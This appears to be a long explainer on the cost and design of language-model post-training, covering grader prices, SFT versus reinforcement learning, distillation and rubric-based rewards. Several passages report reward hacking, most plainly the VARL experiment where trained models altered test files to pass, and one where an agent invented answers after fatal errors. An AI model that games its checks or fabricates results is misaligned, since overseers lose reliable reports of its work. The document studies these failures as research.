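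The environment is a separate expense for tasks on websites and office software. SemiAnalysis, an industry research newsletter, puts the one-time price of a replica website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. One environment can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 site supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. A task that costs $1,000 to write then has a set-up cost of $1,100, or $3.44 per verdict over 320 attempts. Running the check adds very little. Coding environments often hold only one task, since preparing a repository is relatively cheap.

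### Grading 96,000 answers for $43

Judging answers against a rubric can cost nearly as little as checking them with a program, if a cheap model grades well enough. Plesner and colleagues, most of them at Handshake AI, a company that sells training data, tested this on medical, legal and financial questions. The medical questions came from HealthBench and the others from PRBench, a similar set of professional questions with rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions, and only the largest on the other two subjects. The models wrote answers and didn't act as agents.

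Plesner and colleagues first screened 52 possible graders on a sample of medical answers, comparing each grader's verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6. Among models that answered reliably enough to compare, agreement ranged from 51% to 95.5%. Twelve graders then supplied rewards for training. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the trained models as reference graders, and the researchers averaged the results. All three gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 criteria, so the reference is uncertain. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors.

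One training run on the medical questions lasted 100 steps. At each step, the model answered 120 questions eight times each, for a total of 96,000 answers over the run. The table shows what it would cost to grade them all at the recorded prices. F1 measures agreement with the reference graders about which criteria an answer meets, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how the 8-billion-parameter model scored after training on a mixed test of hard and ordinary medical questions. It scored 0.33 before training.

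| Grader | Cost per 1,000 answers | Bill for 96,000 answers | F1 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,787 | Reference grader | Not used for training |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,571 | Reference grader | Not used for training |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-20B | $0.08 | $8 | 0.81 | 0.37 |

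If a person marked each answer in five minutes for $40 an hour, the same job would cost $320,000.

Most of the cost gap between the models comes from the price per token. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much. As a reference grader, Opus judged one criterion per call and reasoned at greater length, while the training graders judged up to three per call. Opus still cost about 80 times as much as Gemma in the screening test, where it used the same cheaper settings as the other models.

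The grader that agreed most closely with the reference graders was not reliably the best one for training. On the mixed medical questions, Grok 4.20 had an F1 of only 0.71 but produced the best model, which scored 0.46. On the financial questions, GPT-oss-120B had an F1 of 0.76 and produced a model that scored 0.38, while five graders with F1s between 0.66 and 0.77 all produced models that scored 0.45. One possible reason is that F1 treats every criterion equally, whereas GRPO uses the differences in weighted scores between answers to the same question. If a grader makes the same mistake on all eight answers, its F1 falls but the order of the answers doesn't change.

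Agreement was still informative, especially about very weak graders. When Plesner and colleagues left out one grader whose training runs had failed, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores explained by the choice of grader. Across the three subjects, Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best grader on average and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy would have saved even more but achieved 82% of the improvement overall and only 46% on the mixed medical questions.

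With Qwen3 8B as the grader, models of all three sizes finished below their starting scores, although the grader's F1 was 0.74. The 8-billion-parameter model, which was in effect grading itself, fell from 0.33 to 0.11 for unknown reasons. With LFM2 24B, the grader that agreed least with the references, the smallest model's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. Plesner and colleagues kept these failures in their results but excluded runs that never finished because an API was unstable or grading cost too much. Grok 4.20, for instance, has results only for the largest model on the medical questions.

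Paying $12,787 for Opus might have produced a better model, but Plesner and colleagues could not test this because they could not afford to train with any of the reference graders. They picked Gemma 4 26B as a good compromise after seeing the training results, and they ran no controlled repeats to separate the grader's effect from chance. They trained models from only one small family and did not test for gaming, which other experiments have found with weak graders. In law and finance, answers grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every grader, and the added length could be useful detail or padding.

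Li and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a stronger grader. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with four graders. Its HealthBench score was 60.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, 62.3 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 66.4 with a 235-billion-parameter one. GPT-oss-120B, about half the size of the largest grader, gave almost the same score, 66.2. Both studies fit the idea that a grader has to be reasonably capable, but that spending more than that requires improves results little. Neither establishes how capable the grader has to be, so a developer would do well to try a few in short training runs before choosing the cheapest.

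Grading agents costs more than grading written answers, because the record of an agent's work is longer and the grader may have to open files. AutoRubric sends the whole record to the model again for each criterion, and Dücker and colleagues stopped one test of it with GPT-5.4 because it was too expensive. Their own grader, Gandalf, judged about half a rubric in each session, so it could reuse what it had already read. With Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the strongest existing grader at a fifth of the cost. A low token price didn't guarantee a low bill, because Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 1.5 times as many calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro when it ran Gandalf, and read and reasoned more in each one.

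### Computing and repairs

Imitation can use a single good run per task, but for reinforcement learning the developer pays to generate a whole group of attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this cost for a leading model. They assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

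If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. This would exceed the price of most tasks in Barber and Denain's range, even excluding the compute needed to update the model.

All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, and they conclude that labs should spend more on each task. Their inputs are also uncertain. The token price is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which includes a margin, so a lab's own cost would be lower. The run length was a forecast. They put typical runs at the time at about 100,000 tokens, which would make one training run cost $96 per task, though hard software tasks can take millions of tokens. They predicted in August 2025 that labs would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, but $200 to $2,000 was still the usual range when Barber and Denain did their interviews.

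Experiments by Plesner and colleagues give a measured comparison on a smaller scale. Training took about 11,300 hours on H100 chips, including runs that never finished, or roughly 250 hours for each of the 46 completed runs. Gemma 4 26B could grade 96,000 answers in about 14 hours on a dedicated H100. With a grader that needed so little computing, generating the answers and updating the model took most of the total. For agents, the environment adds to this total. According to 虎嗅网, it has to return to its original state after each attempt and keep parallel attempts apart, and in 2025 heavy use sometimes crashed such systems.

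The cost of repairs is harder to estimate because they take an unpredictable amount of expert time. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task against reward hacking. An agent might search for a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the repository. Developers also have to confirm that a task is possible. If the agent never succeeds, the task may be too hard or the check may be broken. A second expert can help find out by trying to solve the task without seeing the solution. On a five-hour banking task at $150 an hour, that adds another $750.

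One interviewee suggested discarding even sound tasks once the agent succeeds in about 70% of its attempts, after which the developer has to pay for new ones. If a task's check is broken, the computing already spent on the task is wasted. At the estimated $2,400 of computing per task, an extra $300 of checking pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that waste by more than 12.5 percentage points. If computing costs only $96, the same checking can't save enough computing to pay for itself, although it might still prevent the agent from learning a bad habit.

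## Experiments that compare imitation with reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more computation than imitation. One argument for using it anyway is that a model trained on rewards learns skills that carry over to new tasks, while a model trained by imitation memorises its examples. Later experiments support part of this argument, but they also show that the results depend heavily on the demonstrations.

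### The claim that imitation memorises

The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to write an equation that used four cards and equaled 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass points such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use turns such as "slightly left". Chu and colleagues also changed the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

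Chu and colleagues first trained every model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute for both. The table shows scores in percent on the changed tasks.

| Change in the test | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
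| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning outperformed SFT in every comparison, but with new card values it raised the score by only about three points, and most of the gap arose because further SFT lowered the score. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may also overstate how much ability the model lost. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the test requires "left" gets every step wrong, even if it can still work out the correct direction.

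When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the software could not extract an answer to reward, and every reinforcement learning run failed. But after too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the changed tasks. Within each attempt, a program checked the model's answer and let it try again. With the same amount of computing, reinforcement learning improved the score on the changed text card game by 0.48 points with one check per attempt and by 5.99 points with ten.

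### Tool calling across six model sizes

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used three public datasets (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and a mixture of all three. Each example pairs a request with the correct tool calls, so the same data could serve as demonstrations for SFT or as an answer key for GRPO. The GRPO reward weighted the format at 0.2, the choice of tool at 0.3 and the arguments at 0.5. In the test, a model got credit only if it reproduced all the expected calls.

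On new examples from the dataset used in training, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings, GRPO in two, and SFT followed by GRPO, with half the data for each stage, in one. SFT usually did better even though the GRPO reward used the same scoring function as the test. It also used less compute, because Laskar and colleagues did not equalize compute across the methods and GRPO used much more per example.

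When the training and test datasets differed, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, and GRPO led SFT by less than one point on average. However, 18 of these settings used models trained on the mixture, which contains examples from all three datasets. In the other 36, based on the published scores, GRPO was best in 25 and SFT in 8, and the two tied in one. Across those 36 settings, GRPO led SFT by an average of 1.4 points and a median of 2.2.

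These averages combine large differences in both directions. Before training, the six models averaged 73.7% on xLAM. Training on Glaive lowered this to 64.8% with SFT but raised it to 76.5% with GRPO. Training on ToolACE raised it to 75.3% with SFT but lowered it to 62.6% with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 76.6% to 41.4% after GRPO on ToolACE. Either method can therefore damage an ability the model already had. The cause is unclear. It may be the share of examples where the right response is to call no tool, although this share is high in both datasets (56% in ToolACE and 73% in Glaive).

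Some of the damage blamed on imitation may come from how much of the model the training changes. Laskar and colleagues ran SFT with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. When they instead used full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on xLAM, compared with 88.0% with LoRA. On ToolACE and Glaive, full fine-tuning left the model worse than before training.

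### Giving imitation as many runs as reinforcement learning

GRPO with groups of eight learns from eight attempts at each problem, while ordinary SFT often trains on only one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains the gap between them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

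The SFT data contained one correct solution per problem, either from the stronger model Qwen3-14B or from the model just trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Both sources brought the student to about the level of RL in mathematics, but not on the other tasks, where solutions from the RL-trained model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

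Hou and colleagues then matched the SFT data to the reinforcement learning data in several ways:

| What they matched | What the SFT data contained | Approximate number of runs | Result on the other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | One correct run per problem | 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| Solvable problems | One correct run for each problem that the model solved at least once during reinforcement learning | 10,000 | Better than matching all problems, despite less data |
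| Correct runs | As many correct runs per problem as reinforcement learning had produced | 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| All runs | The same correct runs plus 98,000 wrong ones | 138,000 | About level with reinforcement learning |

The wrong runs may have helped because they still contained correct steps. SFT did better than RL on the other tasks when all runs were matched and 90% of the data came from the RL-trained model.

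Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods. They used a language model to label 138 methods in the solutions and found that more of the rare methods had enough examples in the larger datasets. Models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on new tasks and solved more questions with them. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because larger datasets differ in other ways too. Hou and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that reinforcement learning learns all the correct methods equally, while SFT generalises only to methods that are common enough in its data.

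Most of the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't mean that a developer can skip reinforcement learning. The scores may also partly reflect the form of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the student scored 9.2% before training and 1.1% after imitating Qwen3-14B, while the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Guessing gives about 10%, so the 1.1% score suggests that the scoring software often failed to find an answer it could read.

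### Agents whose tools or surroundings change

An agent's tools can change after training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 simulated tasks that involved looking up places and doing calculations. They trained one version with full-parameter SFT and another with GRPO, using comparable amounts of compute. Both versions performed nearly perfectly as long as the tools stayed the same.

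The GRPO agent did better than the SFT agent when the tools had random names, when a familiar tool's description forbade its use, and when an error message pointed to a replacement. After such errors, the SFT agent often carried on as if its call had succeeded. Its demonstrations contained only successful calls, so it had probably never needed to read a result closely before choosing the next action.

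Both agents did badly when the test reversed the order in which two tools had to run, and they rarely refused tasks that had become impossible. After a fatal error, the SFT agent ignored the message, while the GRPO agent often acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer. The GRPO agent's training had rewarded correct answers on solvable tasks but never admitting that there was no answer.

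Lv and colleagues next changed the demonstrations but kept the training method the same. They disrupted 30% of the SFT examples with renamed tools, unexpected results or fatal errors, and showed the right response to each. At the end of training, ordinary SFT had lost 50.4 points of accuracy on the forbidden-tool test and 45.3 points on the replacement test. With the disrupted examples, the losses were 4.1 and 5.3 points. The share of impossible tasks that the agent refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%.

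Training on each kind of disruption mainly fixed the failure it resembled. Training on examples of fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2%, but the agent still lost 38.9 points on the forbidden-tool test. The disruptions also resembled the tests quite closely, so the agent might do less well with unanticipated changes. Still, the experiment shows that much of the SFT agent's rigidity came from what its demonstrations left out.

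Reinforcement learning can improve an agent far more in its training environment than in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping site, a search tool for answering questions, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. In the training environment, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. In the other four, they rose by an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

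Transfer was much stronger within an environment than between environments. Training the larger model on easy shopping tasks improved its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Learning to search for answers, a similar task, raised its overall shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, but training in the grid world lowered it to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent came to rely on that list. Xi and colleagues did not train any agents by SFT, so their results show how well the gains from reinforcement learning transfer, but not whether imitation would have done worse.

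### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. In tool calling, SFT usually did better than reinforcement learning on new examples from the dataset used for training. Reinforcement learning usually did better when card values, directions or tool names changed, but its gains shrank to a few points when the whole environment was new. A demonstration teaches exact tokens, which is efficient while those tokens are correct, but they can become wrong when a detail of the task changes.

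The source of the demonstrations matters too. A stronger model's solutions differ from the student's own in wording and layout as well as quality, and SFT teaches the student all of these differences. Hou and colleagues got better transfer from a model close to the student. The student also makes errors that its teacher never made, and these can compound over a long run. Prolonged imitation can do harm even when the data comes from the model itself. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions when Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on its own replies. The company suggests that because any finite batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, each update moves the model a little, and the fixed replies gradually become off-policy.

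Reinforcement learning also produces new runs throughout training, including mistakes and recoveries, while a set of demonstrations contains only what its makers put in. Hou and colleagues added more runs to the demonstrations, Lv and colleagues added more varied situations, and both closed much of the gap with reinforcement learning. For models that read images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also explains the gap by the training data, and it proposes filtering the SFT examples.

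SFT and reinforcement learning can draw on much of the same information. An automated check had confirmed the answers in Hou and colleagues' correct solutions, so their SFT model benefited from the same kind of verifier as the model trained by reinforcement learning. The most useful experiment for agents would compare the two methods on agent tasks, using the same number of runs for each. Hou and colleagues matched the number of runs but used problems with a single written answer, while Lv and colleagues tested agents but matched the amount of computing instead.

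### How much computing on-policy distillation saves

On-policy distillation avoids some of these problems because the student model makes its own attempts and a teacher model scores every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already imitated a teacher's outputs, and both used only mathematics and coding tasks. The benchmarks include AIME, an American mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

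| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on all three with a tenth of the computing time. But a developer without a suitable teacher would have to train one first, which could take far more computing time than distillation saves.

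Thinking Machines obtained a similar result with its own software. A student model trained to imitate 400,000 examples scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimated that ordinary imitation would need two million examples to reach 70%. That would take 9 times as much computing as distillation if the teacher's examples already existed, and 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them. No one ran the larger imitation experiment, so the estimated saving depends on an extrapolated trend.

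A second experiment helps explain the speed. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with the trained model in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the reinforcement learning had gone into finding a good strategy, which the copy only had to imitate.

Whether distillation beats direct reinforcement learning can depend on how the teacher was trained. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) first improved an 8-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 79.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained directly with GRPO. Distillation from the same teacher before reinforcement learning did worse than GRPO. They found the same ordering with two other pairs of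 models. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using scarce checked examples to train the teacher, then distilling it into the student.

It is less clear whether distillation widens or narrows the range of problems a student can solve. The Qwen team gave its models 64 attempts at each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Reinforcement learning left this score unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 problems and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 problems. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each gain was one problem.

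*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives contrary evidence with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a teacher trained with GRPO. On AIME 2024, distillation raised the student's score on a single attempt from 4.2% to 12.0%, but lowered its score with 1,024 attempts per problem from 70.0% to 53.3%. Such a loss would matter to a developer planning further reinforcement learning, which needs some correct attempts to reinforce.

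### A reward for being correct and resembling human work

Human demonstrations can help to reward a model's own attempts, even though people can't act as the teacher in on-policy distillation. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations in two stages to teach models where to click on a screen. Experts carried out more than 10,000 tasks, and annotators marked every visible element in screenshots from these sessions. The models first imitated 700,000 examples based on these marks. They then attempted another 10,000 examples, with a reward that depended on how close each click was to the marked element, and their accuracy improved further.

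Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, put both signals into one reward. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. The policy attempts a task, and an automated verifier gives the result 1 or 0.
2. A second model, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that the result came from the demonstrations and not from the policy.
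3. The reward for GRPO is the product of the two numbers.
4. The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest correct outputs, so it learns to spot new habits.

As a formula:

reward = (1 if the check passes, otherwise 0) × D

Suppose the discriminator gives the tidy date fix 0.6, a sprawling rewrite 0.1 and a small patch 0.7, and only the small patch fails the tests. Multiplying each score by the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, gives rewards of 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Adding them would give 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, so the failed patch would still get a positive reward for looking human-written.

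Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on bugs in programming-competition entries, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same as reinforcement learning with tests alone, and its edits were similar in size to human ones. The model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. The SFT model learned to make small edits but fixed hardly any more bugs. Training on the discriminator's reward alone didn't raise the share of bugs fixed either; an edit's correctness is much harder to recognise than its small size.

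In the second test, models wrote short stories. No program can check a story's quality, so a language model compared each one with a human story. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean parity with people. Models trained on the comparison alone won slightly more often, but their stories were more alike. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The discriminator was given summaries of the stories' plot, style and tone. When given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung back and forth during training.

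The third experiment used a flawed verifier. Models had to combine numbers to reach a target and submit their solution with a test file, which they could alter to make any answer pass. VARL raised the share of problems the model actually solved from 20% to 60%, and only about 1% of its outputs gained reward by altering the tests. When Damani and colleagues used SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the tests alone, more than 96% of outputs gained reward this way. Penalties for drifting from the SFT model didn't stop the model from altering the tests.

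An ideal discriminator helps show why VARL resisted the loophole. For any feature of a passing output, it would give

D = h / (h + m)

where h is the feature's share among the demonstrations and m its share among the policy's passing outputs. The demonstrations in this test came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them altered the tests. If the policy altered the tests in 90% of its passing outputs, those outputs would earn 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, while honest solutions would earn 0.9. Overusing the loophole therefore makes it less profitable. In the experiment, alterations briefly became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared.

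By the same formula, this pressure would stop once the policy altered tests as often as the demonstrations did, so the observed 1% is better than the simple theory predicts. The formula also implies that VARL would encourage altering tests if most of the demonstrations did so. GRPO's scaling can also encourage it. If three attempts leave the tests unchanged and fail, and a fourth passes by altering them, the fourth attempt's reward of 0.1 is still the highest in the group, and the scaling gives it the same advantage as a reward of 1.

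Damani and colleagues report that training two models against each other can be unstable, and that careful engineering controlled the instability but did not eliminate it. VARL also needs many examples, and these experiments used between 15,000 and 25,000 for each task. All three tasks required a single written output, so the method has not been tested on the long sequences of tool calls that agents make.

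## Experiments that compare preferences, rubrics and automated checks as rewards

The fairest experiments change only the reward and keep the starting model, tasks and training method the same. Several recent studies come close, but most train models that write a single answer, and only one of the studies below concerns language-model agents.

### Rubrics against a single overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether giving a model grader a rubric makes its rewards more useful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of about 20,000 questions, one medical and one scientific. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Language models had written the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, an essential criterion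 required the right formula for the dose, and an important one required an explanation of why doctors give only part of that dose at first.

The weighted sum used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the baselines, the grader gave a mark out of ten, either with no rubric or after comparing the answer with the reference. The looser method, a single mark based on the whole rubric, beat the mark given with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions.

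A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The models trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and took a test on 1,000 others:

| What the grader had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
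| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the grader only the reference answer improved on the plain rating by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer improved on it by 8.1. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the grader something specific to check. Using the same general criteria for every question, such as being concise, worked less well than writing a rubric for each question. Covering more criteria also seemed to matter more than weighting them by importance. In another comparison, full rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, rubrics with only the essential criteria to 34.9%, and full rubrics without the importance labels to 38.8%.

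The HealthBench results may overstate the benefit of training with rubrics, because HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. A model could have learned to satisfy that grader. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model improved. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preferences.

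### A verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is formally a rubric with one criterion, so RLVR is a special case of training on rubrics. This description leaves out who or what decides whether the criterion is met.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward for models that answer questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with a target that the language model never sees. They audited this reward on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 abnormal ones, then repeated the audit without the program, leaving every decision to the language model.

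Removing the program hardly changed accuracy on ordinary responses, which was 95.0% with it and 95.3% without it. But the false-positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool the grader. The reward without the program therefore gives a policy more errors to exploit, even though both rewards use the same formula. Even with the program, the false-positive rate on adversarial responses was high because a model still had to find the value to check.

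### Rubrics against reward models trained on preferences

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times with the same prompts, settings and training budget, changing only the reward. One version used Skywork, a publicly available reward model trained on preferences. Another used rubrics that GPT-5 wrote from the prompts alone, with a Qwen3.5 model judging each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. Other versions used the Qwen3.5 model's overall rating or a combination of signals. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and WritingBench tests writing.

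| Source of the reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork, trained on preferences | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Rubrics alone averaged 47.2 across these two tests and a second test of instruction following, compared with 44.2 for Skywork. Nearly all of that lead came from IFEval. On writing, Skywork scored 0.8 points higher than rubrics alone, which is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A survey by Chen and colleagues reports evidence that checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single score. In this experiment, that was true for precise instructions but not for writing.

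The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback, because Skywork has 8 billion parameters, while the rubric grader has 35 billion and had GPT-5's help. Yet Skywork was better at ranking finished answers on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where it scored 84.1 overall and the rubric alone scored 77.0. Skywork also led on the benchmark's questions about precise instructions, by 66.2 to 54.4, but training with it slightly lowered the policy's IFEval score. One possible reason is that the rubrics stated what each training prompt required, whereas Skywork had to infer it from the prompt every time.

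"Rubric-based" and "preference-based" are not opposites, because preferences can also teach a model to write rubrics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, describe a system called Rubric-ARM that does this with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model:

1. The rubric writer reads a prompt and writes criteria for it.
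2. The judge reads the criteria and two answers, and picks the better answer.
3. If the pick matches the preference label, the copy in training gets a reward of 1.
4. Training alternates between the two copies, starting with the judge, so that each learns while the other stays fixed.

Rubric-ARM picked the preferred answer 74.8% of the time on average across ten tests. RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it chooses, averaged 61.7% with 7 billion parameters and 74.0% in its best 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller RM-R1 started from an older model, which could explain part of the gap. However, Rubric-ARM's starting model scored only 58.9% when it wrote and applied rubrics without Rubric-ARM's training, so the training contributed a lot.

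Xu and colleagues then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. They also trained the policy with DPO on pairs labelled by Rubric-ARM, which raised its IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.4. They quote a score of 76.0 from earlier work for the same policy trained with DPO on Skywork's labels. Skywork therefore did not improve IFEval scores in two studies, although it improved other abilities in both.

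Rubric-ARM's judge can only compare answers, so Xu and colleagues computed rewards for GRPO by having the judge compare each attempt with one standard answer from the policy, in both orders. Each attempt gets a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a group in which every attempt beats the standard answer provides no training signal. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) instead trains a judge to score each answer on its own, and GRPO can use that score directly.

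### When a rubric misleads the judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) provide the best evidence on whether adding rubrics to the same preference data helps. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict preferences from about 5,000 pairs, then gave each one rubrics written by the same model before that training. With the rubrics, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for a Tülu 3 model and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3-8B.

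The averages hid large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and picked 300 examples that had at least one good rubric and one poor one:

| Judge | No rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 50.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 61.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A poor rubric was worse than none because it led the judge to choose wrongly where it would otherwise have chosen correctly. The rating method accounts for part of the effect's size, since GPT-5 rated the rubrics on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. A developer writing a rubric for a new task can't use that information.

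Their remedy, C2, samples 16 rubrics for each pair and measures how far each one moves the judge towards the correct answer. The most helpful and most misleading rubrics then form a preference pair for training the rubric writer with DPO. The judge learns to predict preferences and to recognise misleading rubrics, which it ignores when deciding. This raised average accuracy to 58.3% for the Tülu 3 model and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B.

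Policies trained with C2's labels also improved. After DPO with labels from the ordinary reward model, the Tülu 3 policy won 19.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat test that corrects for response length. With C2's labels, it won 25.0%. For Qwen3-8B, the win rate was 38.2% with the ordinary reward model's labels and 40.9% with C2's. The starting model and preference pairs were the same, so these gains came from how C2 used the preferences, not from more human labels.

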